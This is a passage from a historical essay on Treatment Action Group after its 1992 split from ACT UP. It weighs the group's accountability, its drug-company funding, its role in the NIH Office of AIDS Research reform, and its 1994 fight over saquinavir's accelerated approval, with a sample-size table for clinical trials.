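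Settling the questions about demands, interests and money requires looking at what TAG did after 1992. Whether anyone could correct TAG depended mostly on how its founders had set it up.

### Joining by invitation

People who attended ACT UP's Monday night meetings could vote, while TAG chose its own members. Staley began setting up the group in the summer of 1991, when he was still in ACT UP. In Treatment Action Group's *Flying the Coop*, he recalled registering a business name for the Treatment Action Guerrillas that July, opening a checking account and forming a small board, which he thought included himself, Derek Link and Garance Franke-Ruta. The group looked like an ordinary ACT UP affinity group, but the other affinity groups used ACT UP's bank account, and Staley said he had set up the separate structure "surreptitiously." He also said he had told people from the start that they could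 use it to leave, presumably referring to those he hoped would go with him.

The new group soon had wealthy supporters. The entertainment executive David Geffen gave Staley a stack of cash on the beach at Fire Island to pay for the giant condom. By 1998, Kurth reported, TAG's board included Geffen, the media executive Barry Diller, the AIDS researcher David Ho and Mathilde Krim, a founder of the research charity amfAR. TAG then had five full-time staff, two consultants and about 50 volunteers. The board could presumably dismiss a bad director or stop a foolish expense, but people with AIDS had not elected it and could not vote it out.

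Not everyone in TAG was wealthy. In 1998 it still had no office, and its staff worked from their apartments. Harrington had supported himself with a computer job in his early ACT UP days. But he was also the son of a prominent San Francisco attorney and had gone to Harvard, a background that prepared him well for arguing with professors. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco treatment activist, told Epstein how much the treatment activists resembled the scientists they were fighting. They were "smart white men," she said, plus "the occasional woman" who insisted that she could do it too. Franke-Ruta was one such woman in TAG. PopMatters describes the circle as educated, white and male even by the standards of ACT UP, whose own members were mostly gay white men. These are impressions rather than head counts, but Roland shared the critics' impression even though she was a treatment activist herself.

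TAG did look beyond this circle at least once. It invited Robert Vázquez-Pacheco, a gay Black New Yorker of Puerto Rican descent who was concerned about access to health care, and he found the setting "unfriendly," according to Schneps Media. His discomfort alone would prove little, but Moisés Agosto, who had moved to New York from Puerto Rico, came to a similar view of the Treatment and Data leaders. He looked up to them but noticed that they could get promising new drugs earlier than other people. He eventually decided that they had little interest in getting treatment to disenfranchised communities.

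Making TAG easier to join would not have been enough to bring in more Black and Latino members, though. Agosto translated treatment information into Spanish to show people why it mattered, but he told Epstein that Black and Latino communities generally saw treatment activism as "an upper-middle class, white gay-boy thing to do." They had more pressing worries, and AIDS activism appealed to them mainly when it dealt with prevention and care. TAG might have drawn more of them in if it had worked on those subjects. But a newcomer who wanted it to do so would have needed an invitation to join, and then the agreement of people who had left ACT UP partly to get away from such demands.

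### Lay experts and "lay lay" activists

Gilbert Elbaz, a sociologist who studied ACT UP, called the self-taught specialists "lay experts" and the other members "lay lay" activists, wording that Epstein borrowed. Kramer saw how far the experts had come when he took Harrington to a meeting at the drug company Bristol-Myers. During a break, a company man next to him in the men's room asked, "it is Doctor Harrington, isn't it?"

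The experts' views on placebos also changed as they learned more. ACT UP had long denounced trials that gave some patients a placebo, and its 1989 agenda demanded an end to trials that needed "body counts" to prove that a drug worked. Its treatment activists then began meeting government statisticians, including David Byar, who insisted despite the activists' protests that a placebo was sometimes the fastest way to get a clear answer, and therefore in patients' own interest. By 1991 Eigo was telling a panel that he had once seen no need for placebos but now accepted them in short trials that could quickly answer an important question.

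Eigo had good reasons for changing his mind, and he did not go on to join TAG. But ACT UP members who had missed those meetings would have seen only a negotiator returning from the government with its opinion. They could not easily tell whether he had learned something or given in. The gap in knowledge between the experts and everyone else made honest learning look like co-optation, and it could also have hidden real co-optation.

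Teaching could have narrowed the gap. Elbaz, in *Mouvements sociaux, les nouveaux éducateurs de la santé aux Etats-Unis*, examined ACT UP as a kind of health educator, and treatment activists did teach the public a good deal. They wrote for the gay press and treatment newsletters. The AIDS Treatment Registry in New York published a booklet for patients considering a trial, with a glossary and a long list of questions to consider. The booklet helped patients decide whether to enter a trial, but it did not equip anyone to argue with Harrington about which trials the ACTG should fund. Epstein writes that by 1992 the experts' articles still reached the wider movement, but the experts were less accountable to it.

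In Treatment Action Group's *Turn the Beat Around*, a community representative recalled that Harrington, the first activist on the ACTG's opportunistic infections committee, had been a mentor in the subject and "groomed me to take his place." This gave a seat that activists had fought for to someone competent to fill it. But it also meant that one insider picked the next, with no sign that patients with the illnesses the committee dealt with had any say.

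### The case for a closed group

TAG's founders had good reasons for wanting a smaller group. Barr remembered 900 people at the Monday meeting, and few of them had time to master trial design. A majority vote is a poor way to decide technical questions that most of the voters haven't studied.

In *AIDS Activism as Religious Cult*, a London speech from the later 1990s, Harrington described what the membership might have got wrong. Some factions wanted to stop two trials outright instead of improving them. ACTG 076 tested AZT in pregnancy, and ACTG 175 compared AZT alone with ddI and with combinations of drugs. Harrington counted the results of both among the most dramatic discoveries of the 1990s.

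He was plainly right about ACTG 076, at least. That is a strong argument against letting a mass meeting veto trials, but a weaker one for an unaccountable group, because members can leave the technical judgments to specialists and still choose, question and replace those specialists.

Many of the founders had HIV, which gave them an authority that no vote could confer. Harrington tested positive in 1990. At the 1992 AIDS conference in Amsterdam, he showed slides of infected cells from his own lymph nodes, which Fauci had biopsied, and many in the audience learned then that he had the virus. Having HIV was a safeguard because he would be among the first to suffer from his own bad advice. But it protected only people whose needs were like his, since a trial that enrolled almost no women still gave him the information he needed about his own treatment. By 2001, according to the Schneps Media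 review, all but one of the HIV-positive women in ACT UP had died.

ACT UP was also less open than its rules suggested. Gregg Bordowitz and two other members, annoyed at its slow pace, got a meeting with New York's health commissioner by calling themselves the Metropolitan Health Association. The police arrested them after the commissioner realized who they were. According to *Let the Record Show*, Bordowitz then told the Monday meeting that members could do such things without its permission. He said it was better to leave the large group out, because then nobody could hold it accountable.

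Affinity groups were a fair way to run a stunt, but people also used them to escape an argument. Smith, who criticized TAG for being invitation-only, criticized affinity groups just as harshly. During the campaign to change the definition of AIDS, some members, both white activists and people of color, objected to an action they thought was racist. The planners split off and declared themselves an affinity group, which effectively ended the debate. TAG's founders did much the same thing on a larger scale, leaving ACT UP for good and taking its best government contacts with them.

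In any case, the Monday meeting did not represent people with AIDS well. By Smith's figures, people of color made up two-thirds of the city's AIDS cases in 1993. She wrote that the largest AIDS demonstration up to then was a march of 50,000 Haitians across the Brooklyn Bridge to protest racist immigration policies, and that ACT UP's organizers did not join it. If TAG's founders had stayed and obeyed every vote, they would have answered to a few hundred mostly white activists.

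### Who TAG spoke for

Officials had nevertheless treated these activists as the voice of patients, and Epstein argues that this gave the activists much of their influence. Researchers needed patients to enroll in trials and follow instructions, so they wanted to know what patients would tolerate. They also believed the activists could mobilize hundreds or thousands of angry people against them. Donald Abrams, a San Francisco AIDS researcher, resented the activists' role. He asked what right they had to think they represented the gay community when he was part of it too, as a researcher. Roland later admitted that Abrams had a point: "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented *activists*."

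After January 1992, TAG could not claim to represent even ACT UP's activists. Its mission statement called it a "research and policy think tank," a claim to expertise rather than to speak for anyone. It therefore needed to be right more than representative, and many people were ready to point out its errors. While lobbying Congress for NIH reform, its members met weekly, and later every other week, with other AIDS organizations in amfAR's boardroom. Rival activists publicly attacked it in 1994 over faster drug approval.

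But TAG kept the advantages of representation when it left ACT UP. Harrington still held one of the ACTG seats meant for the communities that AIDS had hit hardest, and ACT UP could no longer hold him accountable for what he did there. The treatment activists also had considerable power over what counted as a treatment issue. Jason Heyman, whom one of them had ordered out of a meeting for raising alternative treatments, called them "a wall" between other activists and the establishment.

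Carter's charge that TAG had no community presence was therefore largely true. Other organizations could argue with TAG, and its board could restrain it, but patients outside the group could not vote on its positions or remove its leaders. They could have voted at ACT UP's Monday night meetings, although few of the people with the worst access to treatment attended.

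## Was TAG captured by drug companies or by the NIH?

TAG took drug-company money in its first year, and by 1998 such money made up half its budget. This is the strongest evidence that the companies had captured it, but TAG's conduct mostly suggests otherwise. Its members blockaded two drug companies within thirteen months of leaving ACT UP, and in 1993 they helped persuade Congress to pass a law that took control of the AIDS research budget away from Fauci and the other NIH institute directors. TAG's support for that law is hard to reconcile with capture by the NIH. The evidence about the companies is less clear, especially for the later 1990s, when TAG had the most to lose by offending them.

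### A million dollars from Burroughs Wellcome

Staley was an unlikely person to ask Burroughs Wellcome for money. In amfAR's *Awards of Courage*, he calls the fight to lower the price of AZT his most prominent campaign in ACT UP. In 1989 he and others invaded the company's complex and chained themselves to a radiator. That September, seven ACT UP members stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange with a foghorn and a banner reading "Sell Wellcome." The company cut the price 20 percent the same month, to $6,400 a year, according to POZ's *All in Good Time*.

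By early 1992 Staley was asking drug companies to fund community-based trials, which doctors run in ordinary practices and clinics instead of university hospitals. On February 24, a month after TAG's founders walked out, ACT UP debated whether these requests amounted to collusion with the industry, according to a TAG chronology.

In response to the requests, Burroughs Wellcome soon gave amfAR $1 million for community-based research. Epstein credits TAG with brokering the grant. The journalist Celia Farber described the terms in *Money Changes Everything*, a column for Spin magazine that September. Farber distrusted AZT and disliked the gift, so her account needs some caution. She reports that Staley announced the grant on June 30, speaking for ACT UP, not TAG. The money covered that year and could be renewed after reviews of the trials' progress. ACT UP had approached 50 drug companies and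 hoped to raise $5 million in 1992.

Staley still spoke for ACT UP, had founded TAG and sat on amfAR's board, so it was hard to tell which group had made the bargain. Bill Dobbs, a longtime ACT UP member, said that Staley could do whatever he wanted with TAG but had used ACT UP "as a club to beat the drug companies with." According to Farber, though, most ACT UP members had voted for the fundraising campaign. If asking the industry for money was collusion, they had colluded too, although Dobbs thought that many of them had not understood what they were voting on.

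Dobbs's better argument was that money makes its recipients dependent, because they then have something to lose. AmfAR was open to this kind of pressure, since it could not count on a second year's grant. TAG had much less at stake. It received $10,000 from Burroughs Wellcome, while Project Inform received $150,000 and Test Positive Aware Network, a Chicago group, received $350,000, half its budget.

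Staley told the Village Voice that he would "take money from the devil" to save his own life and his friends'. He was probably sincere, but a sincere person can still go easy on a donor, so what TAG's members said about AZT after they took the money is better evidence. Three weeks after the press conference, TAG released *AIDS Research at the NIH*, a review of federal research by Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves, who later lobbied Congress for the group. They asked what good it did to speed up drug approval if the result was to replace AZT with "other mediocre, toxic, expensive" drugs of the same type (Gonsalves and Harrington 1992). The word "other" implied that AZT had the same faults. They also called drug companies "craven."

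Harrington went further at the 1994 AIDS conference in Yokohama, where he argued against starting antiviral drugs early in the infection. He compared early treatment to "burning your last candle at noon," according to *TAG at Ten*, the Treatment Action Group's chronology of its first decade. Burroughs Wellcome had paid for billboards urging people to get tested and start treatment early, so his advice was bad for its sales. By then the Concorde trial had discredited early AZT, so his position was easier to take. The 1992 review is stronger evidence because it came out when AZT was still the standard treatment.

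In April 1992, between the ACT UP debate and the gift, Burroughs Wellcome also sponsored a "Day of Dialogue" for AIDS groups. Such hospitality could plausibly lead to what Kwak called cultural capture, since people find it awkward to attack a company that has just entertained them. But in a chronology published ten years later, TAG called the event "one of the first drug-company community junkets." At least in hindsight, TAG largely understood why companies paid for such events.

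### The fights with Astra and Roche

On January 27, 1992, five days after the split, eight TAG members chained themselves to trucks at the entrance to Astra Pharmaceuticals in Westborough, Massachusetts. Astra sold foscarnet, a drug for cytomegalovirus (CMV) retinitis, an eye infection that can blind people with AIDS. Foscarnet cost at least $10,000 a year, compared with roughly $8,000 for ganciclovir, the main alternative. Some activists hoped that a new trial would widen the drug's use and so lower its price. Astra said it would not consider any change until it had formally added the trial's results to the drug's labeling, according to Pink Sheet.

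CBS's *60 Minutes* covered the blockade and interviewed Staley. It is less clear that patients gained anything, since POZ's *The High Cost of Living* lists foscarnet among the drugs whose prices activists challenged "with mixed results." Harrington later told Kurth that TAG's demonstrations "got no coverage, and they changed no policies," though the blockade did get coverage. He had come to believe that after Bill Clinton's election a phone call could do more than a protest.

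TAG's quarrel with Hoffmann-La Roche lasted longer. It began over ddC, an antiviral drug the FDA had not yet approved. On the day of the Astra blockade, FDA investigators seized underground ddC from buyers' clubs, which supplied patients with unapproved drugs. TAG said Roche had tipped off the investigators after refusing to set up a substantial free-access program. In Roche's defense, the company had given free ddC to more than 3,000 patients, according to Epstein, and the FDA found that the underground product contained anywhere from none to twice the stated dose.

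The open break came over Roche's tat inhibitor, an experimental drug that blocked a protein HIV uses to speed up its reproduction. No other company was developing one. Roche postponed the first human trial in May 1991, offered to sell the drug to the highest bidder, and changed its mind half a year later. It then made little progress in 1992. Activists suspected that it wanted to avoid paying for another free-access program like the one for ddC.

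On January 16, 1993, members of ACT UP and TAG disrupted a meeting Roche was holding for AIDS groups, and police arrested two people. The activists on the company's Community Advisory Board resigned together. TAG and ACT UP then wrote to Roche that there could be "no more polite dialogue" and threatened to boycott its products, laboratories and home care services. On February 9, members of both groups chained themselves to gates and trucks at Roche's site in Nutley, New Jersey.

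The activists were fighting for a drug that turned out not to work, as researchers reported in Berlin that June. John James, who edited the newsletter AIDS Treatment News, had earlier wondered why Roche had so little interest in its own drug and asked, "What might it know that we don't?" TAG may therefore have misjudged the science, but it did not wait politely for Roche to explain itself, which matters more to the question of capture. The activists who resigned from the advisory board also gave up the kind of access that TAG's critics thought its members valued most.

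At the same Berlin conference, federally funded researchers presented a trial in which adding ddC to AZT had helped patients no more than staying on AZT alone, but they stressed a subgroup that seemed to benefit. Harrington writes in *Activist Corpses Borne in Protest, Furtive Legislative Coups* that Derek Link of TAG jumped up and asked the presenter, Margaret Fischl, "How much is Roche paying you to say this?" Staley had faced much the same accusation in ACT UP the year before.

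However, TAG did not lose its known donor, Burroughs Wellcome, over any of this. The company did not make foscarnet, and Roche's ddC was a potential rival to its AZT, so a group friendly to Burroughs Wellcome could have attacked Astra and Roche comfortably. The blockades show that TAG had not become timid toward the industry in general. The best evidence of its independence from Burroughs Wellcome is what its members said about AZT.

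### Half the budget

TAG had little money at first, and its members met almost every week in an apartment or a loft. In the spring of 1993 it received $100,000 from Red, Hot & Blue, an AIDS charity project, and $25,000 from the Royal S. Marks Foundation Fund. These grants let Harrington and Gonsalves work full-time, mainly on NIH reform. TAG's most important early campaign therefore did not depend on drug-company money.

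In February 1998, Kurth put TAG's yearly budget at half a million dollars, "half of it drug-company grants." That is about $250,000, or 25 times what Burroughs Wellcome gave in 1992. TAG now had five full-time staff, some of whom would probably have lost their jobs if industry support had suddenly ended. That April, the Marks fund promised TAG $100,000 a year for three years, which reduced this risk somewhat but covered only about a fifth of the budget.

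Kurth did not name the companies, and their number matters. If ten companies had each given $25,000, TAG could have offended any one of them and survived, but a single company giving the whole $250,000 could have closed down half its work by withdrawing the money. American charities must publish tax returns showing how much they raise, but they may withhold their donors' names, so outsiders still cannot judge how far a group depends on particular companies unless it chooses to tell them.

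TAG kept attacking drug companies after its budget grew. In June 1997, Harrington's "Cynical Swiss Saquinavir Scam" accused Roche of promoting too weak a version of its new AIDS drug. In November 1999, TAG advised the FDA to reject adefovir, an antiviral made by Gilead, and the agency's outside advisers voted 13 to 1 against it. Few things an advocacy group can do cost a drug company more than opposing approval. It is unknown whether Roche or Gilead was funding TAG at the time, so these cases are good evidence that TAG was independent of the industry but don't prove that it would oppose a donor.

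The more worrying sign is that TAG seems to have stopped protesting drug prices. *TAG at Ten* lists no such protest between the Astra blockade and the end of 1998, though prices became much more important to patients in those years. The first protease inhibitor cost over $7,000 a year from 1995, and patients had to take it with at least two other drugs. POZ reported that mainstream consumer groups and the usually quiet state programs that bought AIDS drugs for poor patients had joined activists in protesting. TAG kept fighting the companies over doses, the size of trials and the speed of development, but it apparently left prices, where the companies had the most money at risk, to others.

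A captured group might well behave like this, but so might a group that simply specialized in research, as TAG had left ACT UP to do. At least its first blockade had been about prices. The list is also TAG's own selection of events and may leave some out. Settling the matter would require knowing whether TAG's staff ever considered a price campaign and dropped it for fear of losing a grant. The silence on prices is therefore only suggestive of capture, though it fits the critics' old complaint that treatment activists cared more about developing drugs than about how people would pay for them.

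### Reading the NIH's AIDS research

The charge about government scientists is easier to test, because TAG spent years trying to change how those scientists divided up their money. On February 25, 1992, the day after ACT UP debated Staley's dealings with industry, Gonsalves, Harrington and Link met the deputy director of the NIH Office of AIDS Research (OAR). This small office was supposed to coordinate AIDS work across the agency. Its staff gave them a 750-page list of grants and contracts and two boxes of summaries. These records helped TAG write the critique that would transform the OAR, and Gonsalves and Harrington thanked the staff warmly.

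Gonsalves and Harrington read the abstracts of 2,625 AIDS awards the NIH made in fiscal year 1991, along with summaries of hundreds of projects in the NIH's own laboratories, though people often say they read every AIDS grant the NIH had made. They had to match the list of awards to the abstracts by hand because the two databases didn't match. An abstract shows what the money is for but not whether the work is any good. Gonsalves and Harrington admitted this, remarking that of course the projects looked good on paper, since the NIH would not have funded them otherwise.

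Even so, nobody else had attempted it. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had reviewed the NIH's AIDS program in a 1991 report from National Academy Press. The review committee's charge could have covered a detailed evaluation of the research, but the committee decided that this would take more time and money than it had. It mostly examined how the NIH managed the program.

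Gonsalves and Harrington found that the NIH had spent $800 million on AIDS in 1991, almost a tenth of its budget, through 18 institutes, centers and divisions that hardly coordinated their work. They called these "fiercely autonomous fiefdoms." Fauci's institute, NIAID, had 53 percent of the money and the National Cancer Institute had 20 percent. Six institutes ran clinical trials of AIDS treatments, but their networks had little or no contact with one another. The panels of scientists that scored grant applications judged each one on its merits and did not consider what the whole program was missing. Researchers studied the virus a good deal, but did much less work on how it destroyed the immune system, on wasting and on damage to the nervous system.

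The OAR collected the institutes' budget requests but could not make them spend the money as they had promised, and two of the smaller institutes had ignored its suggestions. The review also traced the AIDS budget request for fiscal year 1993 as it went up to the president.

| Who set the figure | AIDS research request for 1993 |
|---|---|
| Directors of the NIH institutes | $1,329 million |
| Fauci, as head of the OAR | $1,195 million |
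| The assistant secretary for health | $1,010 million |
| The Department of Health and Human Services | $893 million |
| The president | $873 million |

The final figure was 3.8 percent above the previous year's budget, but the Commerce Department expected research costs to rise by 5.1 percent, so AIDS research faced a cut in real terms.

Some of the review's advice would have pleased the NIH. Gonsalves and Harrington wanted Congress to double the agency's whole budget, to $16 billion, and to restore the success rate of grant applications to 40 percent. They blamed the shortage of money for most of the weak programs they found. A group captured by the NIH would certainly have asked for more money for it too. Gonsalves and Harrington also wrote that patients could not get the treatments they needed without national health care. That is hard to reconcile with Wolfe's charge that TAG had separated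 medicine from politics, although TAG put its lobbying effort into the OAR.

But the review also proposed to take power away from the people who ran the institutes. Fauci was director of NIAID, head of the OAR and chief of a laboratory. Gonsalves and Harrington wanted the OAR to be able to move AIDS money from one institute to another. They saw some advantage in Fauci's running the OAR while it was weak, because he at least controlled half the AIDS budget through NIAID. Once the office could take money from other institutes, though, they thought it would be unfair for a rival director to run it, so Fauci would have to step down as its head.

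In his foreword, Larry Kramer called the review one of the most important documents about AIDS that his readers would ever see. He wrote that some activists wanted Fauci removed and that many others preferred to think of him as helpless. This would be an odd way for a group captured by Fauci to open its report.

### How the Office of AIDS Research became law

TAG presented the review at the Amsterdam AIDS conference in July 1992, and the New York Times put the story on its front page. That autumn TAG met NIH director Bernadine Healy and the heads of the institutes, and saw Fauci several times. After Clinton's victory in November, it also went to the staff of Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman, who were preparing a bill to renew the NIH's legal authority. On January 21, the day after Clinton took office, Kennedy introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 1* (1993), which included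 TAG's proposals.

The bill gave the OAR a full-time director, who would be in charge of a single AIDS budget for the whole NIH. Money from Congress would go first to the OAR, which would divide it among the institutes according to a yearly plan. The OAR could also shift funds between institutes and would have its own emergency fund. The institutes would still receive grant applications and pay for the research, and the OAR would not run their projects.

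The alarmed institute directors held an emergency meeting and suggested that Healy propose a one-year study of the changes. Harrington thought such a study would have stopped the changes altogether. Healy instead forwarded the directors' letter of objection to the health secretary, Donna Shalala, without endorsing it. She told Harrington that the directors "wanted me to walk the plank on this." Several scientific societies testified against the reform, and Harrington believed that certain directors had arranged the testimony.

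In *Fauci, Anthony S. (1993)*, a June 1993 interview with NIH historians, Fauci said that he and the other institute directors had opposed the budget change "from the very beginning." He feared that an extra layer of bureaucracy would delay funding for scientists. Supporters said that the OAR could redirect funds quickly when the science changed, but Fauci said that science did not work that way and that a small discretionary fund would be enough for emergencies. His argument was reasonable, but he also had a great deal to lose, since NIAID's share of the 1991 AIDS budget was about $424 million.

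TAG responded to the directors by recruiting scientific supporters of its own. AmfAR and the Pediatric AIDS Foundation joined its coalition, and David Ho, who ran a large AIDS research center in New York, testified for the bill. Harrington called Ho's testimony courageous because the NIH could have retaliated against him. Shalala also backed the reform. House Republicans tried to remove the OAR's control of the budget, but the provision survived in committee by one vote.

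The Senate had passed the bill 93 to 4 in February, after adding an amendment by Don Nickles, an Oklahoma Republican, that barred immigrants with HIV and was aimed partly at Haitian refugees. Harrington and Gonsalves watched the debate from Kennedy's office, and Harrington called it "horrible" to see a racist policy attached to a bill meant to help AIDS research. The ban stayed in the final act, which was TAG's greatest victory. TAG had not asked for the ban and could not have stopped it, but the people it kept out had far less influence in Washington than TAG did.

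The House approved its version in May by 290 to 130, and Clinton signed the act on June 10, 1993. The U.S. Code's *Part D* gave the OAR's director a year to produce a comprehensive plan for all the NIH's AIDS work. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *OAR History* says the office had become an "Institute without walls."

### Would a captured group have done this?

Kurth wrote that TAG had taken the OAR from Fauci's grip and filled it with a director of TAG's choosing. This makes the change sound more hostile than it was. The first full-time director, appointed in early 1994, was the immunologist William Paul, who had run a laboratory at Fauci's own institute, according to POZ. Fauci kept NIAID and remained the best-known AIDS official in the country, but he lost the OAR directorship, which he had held since 1988, and he and the other institute directors lost first claim on the AIDS budget.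 This is the clearest evidence in the record that TAG acted against the interests of the officials who had let it in.

The fight continued after the law passed. Fauci had said in 1993 that the institutes would do everything they could to make the new system work. In the summer of 1995, The Scientist's *Notebook* reported, the House Appropriations Committee voted to send AIDS money straight to the institutes again. Fauci then publicly attacked the OAR's consolidated budget, and TAG's *Washington Woes* accused him of working against the office behind the scenes. TAG lobbied hard for the consolidated budget but lost, and the OAR went without its budget power for a year.

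In 1996 TAG ran a newspaper ad in the suburban Chicago district of John Porter, the Republican congressman leading the opposition, to tell voters about the cuts to AIDS research. AmfAR brought in the actress Sharon Stone. That autumn Porter agreed to a compromise that gave the OAR control of the money again, though not as a visible line in the federal budget. The office could also move up to 3 percent of it, about $45 million, between institutes during the year. Treatment Action Group's *Broad, Brilliantly Coordinated Offensive Brings Sneaky Concession From Illinois’ Rep. Porter* tells this story with obvious relish. By then TAG had opposed Fauci over the OAR for almost four years.

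TAG and Fauci stayed on good terms through all this. Harrington had a second lymph node biopsy at the NIH's hospital in August 1996, and in 2000 TAG gave Fauci one of its annual awards. The friendship, which a critic might see as cultural capture, had not stopped TAG from opposing Fauci on the issue that probably mattered most to him as an administrator. Dinners with Fauci had likewise not kept Staley from joining the 1990 march.

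TAG was probably closer in outlook to university scientists than to NIH officials. For his 1993 report on basic research, Gonsalves interviewed thirty leading researchers. He recommended much more money for studies that scientists proposed themselves, rather than work the NIH directed, which would benefit university researchers. Hundreds of them, including three Nobel Prize winners, supported the OAR in 1995, and Ho later joined TAG's board. This alliance may have shaped what TAG thought worth reforming. But the scientific case for basic research was good in 1993, when every approved antiviral drug was failing. Harold Varmus, the Nobel laureate who took over the NIH that year, had opposed the OAR reforms in the spring. By Harrington's account, he found so little coordination when he arrived that he came to support them, although he also had to follow the administration's policy.

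TAG also gained a place in the system it had designed. In December 1994 Paul invited Harrington to join the first full outside evaluation of the NIH's AIDS program, and Harrington wrote the introduction to its report. In 2002 the OAR gave TAG $87,750 for a workshop on tuberculosis and HIV. By then TAG had some reason to protect the OAR, and one would expect TAG to criticize it less freely than it had once criticized NIAID. The grant came ten years after the split, so it can't explain why TAG wanted the reform.

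### What the reform left out

George Carter objected that the reform did not address conflicts of interest or require researchers to test every drug in women. He also told Kurth that studies of alternative treatments received only token sums because of scientists' ties to drug companies.

Carter was only partly right about women. The 1993 act required researchers to include women and minorities in NIH-funded clinical studies, although this rule was separate from TAG's proposals for the OAR. The rule did not cover trials that companies funded themselves, so it fell short of what Carter wanted. His point about alternative treatments is difficult to judge. The NIH may have neglected them because of company influence, but many scientists doubted that they worked.

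Of Carter's complaints, the one about conflicts of interest bears most directly on capture. The new OAR could decide how much each institute spent on AIDS, but this did not let it control researchers who tested a company's drug with public money while taking that company's fees. TAG knew about the problem, as Link's outburst in Berlin showed. By 1998, though, TAG had industry money of its own, so it was poorly placed to lead a campaign against others who took it. There is no evidence that TAG left the subject alone to please its donors, and it had little industry money to protect when the law passed in 1993. The drug industry also had a place on the outside panel that evaluated the AIDS program. According to the government's announcement, carried by Science Blog (1996), the panel included senior representatives of major drug companies as well as people from HIV groups, such as Harrington.

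## Why did TAG and other activists fight over faster drug approval in 1994?

In June 1994 TAG asked the FDA to hold back saquinavir, a new AIDS drug that Hoffmann-La Roche hoped to sell based on a six-month trial. According to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*, more than 50 organizations united to defend the faster approval process, which TAG's founders had helped to win. This dispute is the hardest case for the charge that TAG had been co-opted, because TAG was demanding more proof from a drug company while its critics defended that company's quick route to market. But if the drug was good, patients would have died because of the delay TAG wanted.

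### Approval on a laboratory test

The FDA normally wanted a company to show that its drug helped patients. For an AIDS drug, this meant a trial long and large enough to compare illnesses and deaths among those who took it and those who did not. Accelerated approval, which FDA commissioner David Kessler introduced in April 1992, let a company start selling much sooner, based on a surrogate marker that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In return, the company promised to run further trials after approval, and if these failed, the FDA could take the drug off the market.

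Martin Delaney's Project Inform had campaigned hard for this policy, and the Bush administration's council on deregulation also backed it. New York activists were less enthusiastic. Barr warned that if the FDA handled it badly, activists would lose their ability to collect good data.

The obvious marker was the T-cell count. But a marker that predicts how patients will fare does not necessarily predict whether a drug will help them. Aspirin can lower a fever without treating the infection that caused it. According to Epstein, doctors had recently learned that some heart drugs improved the accepted markers of heart disease but tripled the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest.

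In 1991, ddI became the first AIDS drug that the FDA approved largely because it raised T-cell counts slightly. A trial completed a year later confirmed that patients who switched to it from AZT did modestly better.

### What went wrong with ddC

Roche's ddC came next, and the evidence for it was thin. The excitement had started with a trial of 56 patients who took AZT and ddC together in six dose combinations, with no comparison group. Patients on the higher doses gained about 120 T-cells on average, which was remarkable for people so ill. By late 1991, as many as ten thousand Americans may have been taking bootleg ddC.

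Harrington sat on the FDA's advisory committee as the community's representative when it considered ddC in April 1992. Activists debated the drug at length in a hotel room the night before. Harrington (2001) admits in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* that he had seen no evidence that ddC was safe and effective, but he decided his job was to represent the community and voted to approve it for use with AZT. The committee agreed by eight votes to three, and the FDA approved the drug that June.

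A year later, in Berlin, researchers presented the results of ACTG 155, the much larger federal trial that provoked Link's outburst. Of the patients on AZT, 42 percent had become seriously ill or died, compared with 43 percent of those on ddC and 39 percent of those on both, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The combination had raised T-cell counts more than either drug alone, but the patients who took it did not live longer.

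Roche had promised to conduct its own follow-up studies of ddC, but by the fall of 1994 it had sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of the drug without doing so, according to *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994). A publicly funded trial, ACTG 155, had tested ddC, but its disappointing result had little effect. The FDA left the drug on the market and in August 1994 approved it for use without AZT. TAG had opposed full approval the previous September.

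### What TAG asked for

TAG's members lost patience over d4T, another drug of the same family. Gonsalves, who sat on the advisory committee in May 1994, refused to vote for it. At that hearing, the committee's chair, Deborah Cotton, asked the FDA's David Feigal whether evidence was required, and when he said no, she asked whether it was allowed.

Saquinavir was more important than d4T because it was the first protease inhibitor, a type of drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to finish copying itself. Other companies would expect to win approval with no more proof than the FDA accepted from Roche. Roche's case rested on ACTG 229, in which 302 patients who had already taken AZT received either AZT, ddC and saquinavir together or AZT with one of the other two. After 24 weeks, T-cell counts had risen most in the patients on three drugs. Saquinavir with AZT looked about as good as ddC with AZT,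 but that was a low standard. The trial's researchers warned that it was too small to show whether any of the combinations delayed illness or prolonged life.

On June 16, eight activists, including Barr and Cox, wrote to Kessler. Four signed for TAG and the others for Gay Men's Health Crisis (a New York AIDS service organization), AIDS Action Baltimore and the AIDS Action Council. In *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA*, they urged him not to invite Roche to apply until everyone concerned had discussed how to test the whole class of drugs. They pointed to Roche's record with ddC. They feared that once saquinavir was on sale, researchers would feel obliged to compare every later protease inhibitor with it, even though nobody knew whether saquinavir worked.

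They proposed a "large simple trial," which would have few entry rules and would measure illness and death. Anyone with HIV and fewer than 500 T cells could join. Researchers would randomly assign each patient to one of two doses of saquinavir or to a placebo. Everyone could also take any older drugs they liked, so the placebo group would not go untreated. Patients who had fewer than 50 T cells, or for whom every standard drug had failed, would all get saquinavir. Staley, defending the plan in POZ, put TAG's first estimate at 18,000 patients, about sixty times as many as in ACTG 229.

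The plan would have delayed the sale of saquinavir, though TAG gave no fixed date. Staley expected Roche to apply about six months after he wrote, and said TAG would support the application if the data were good and a follow-up trial was running. But the letter's signers went further than he suggested, offering the trial in place of both accelerated approval, for the time being, and the usual program of free early access. A patient with 200 T cells who was still doing adequately on AZT would have had to enter the trial to get saquinavir. If the three groups were equal in size, that patient would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the placebo.

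### Why TAG wanted so many patients

Suppose 8 percent of patients on standard drugs die within a year, and adding a new drug lowers this to 6 percent. The drug would be well worth having, because it would prevent a quarter of the deaths. The table compares a trial with 100 patients in each group, about the size of ACTG 229, with one that has 6,000 in each group. The larger trial is TAG's 18,000 patients split equally into three groups.

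| | 100 patients per group | 6,000 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths on standard drugs | 8 | 480 |
| Expected deaths with the new drug added | 6 | 360 |
| Difference | 2 | 120 |
| Difference that luck alone would exceed in only 1 trial in 20 | 7 | 55 |

In the small trial, a difference of two deaths is no evidence that the drug works, because chance could easily produce it with a useless drug. About one time in three, at least as many patients would die on the good drug as in the other group. In the large trial, chance could hardly account for a difference of 120 deaths.

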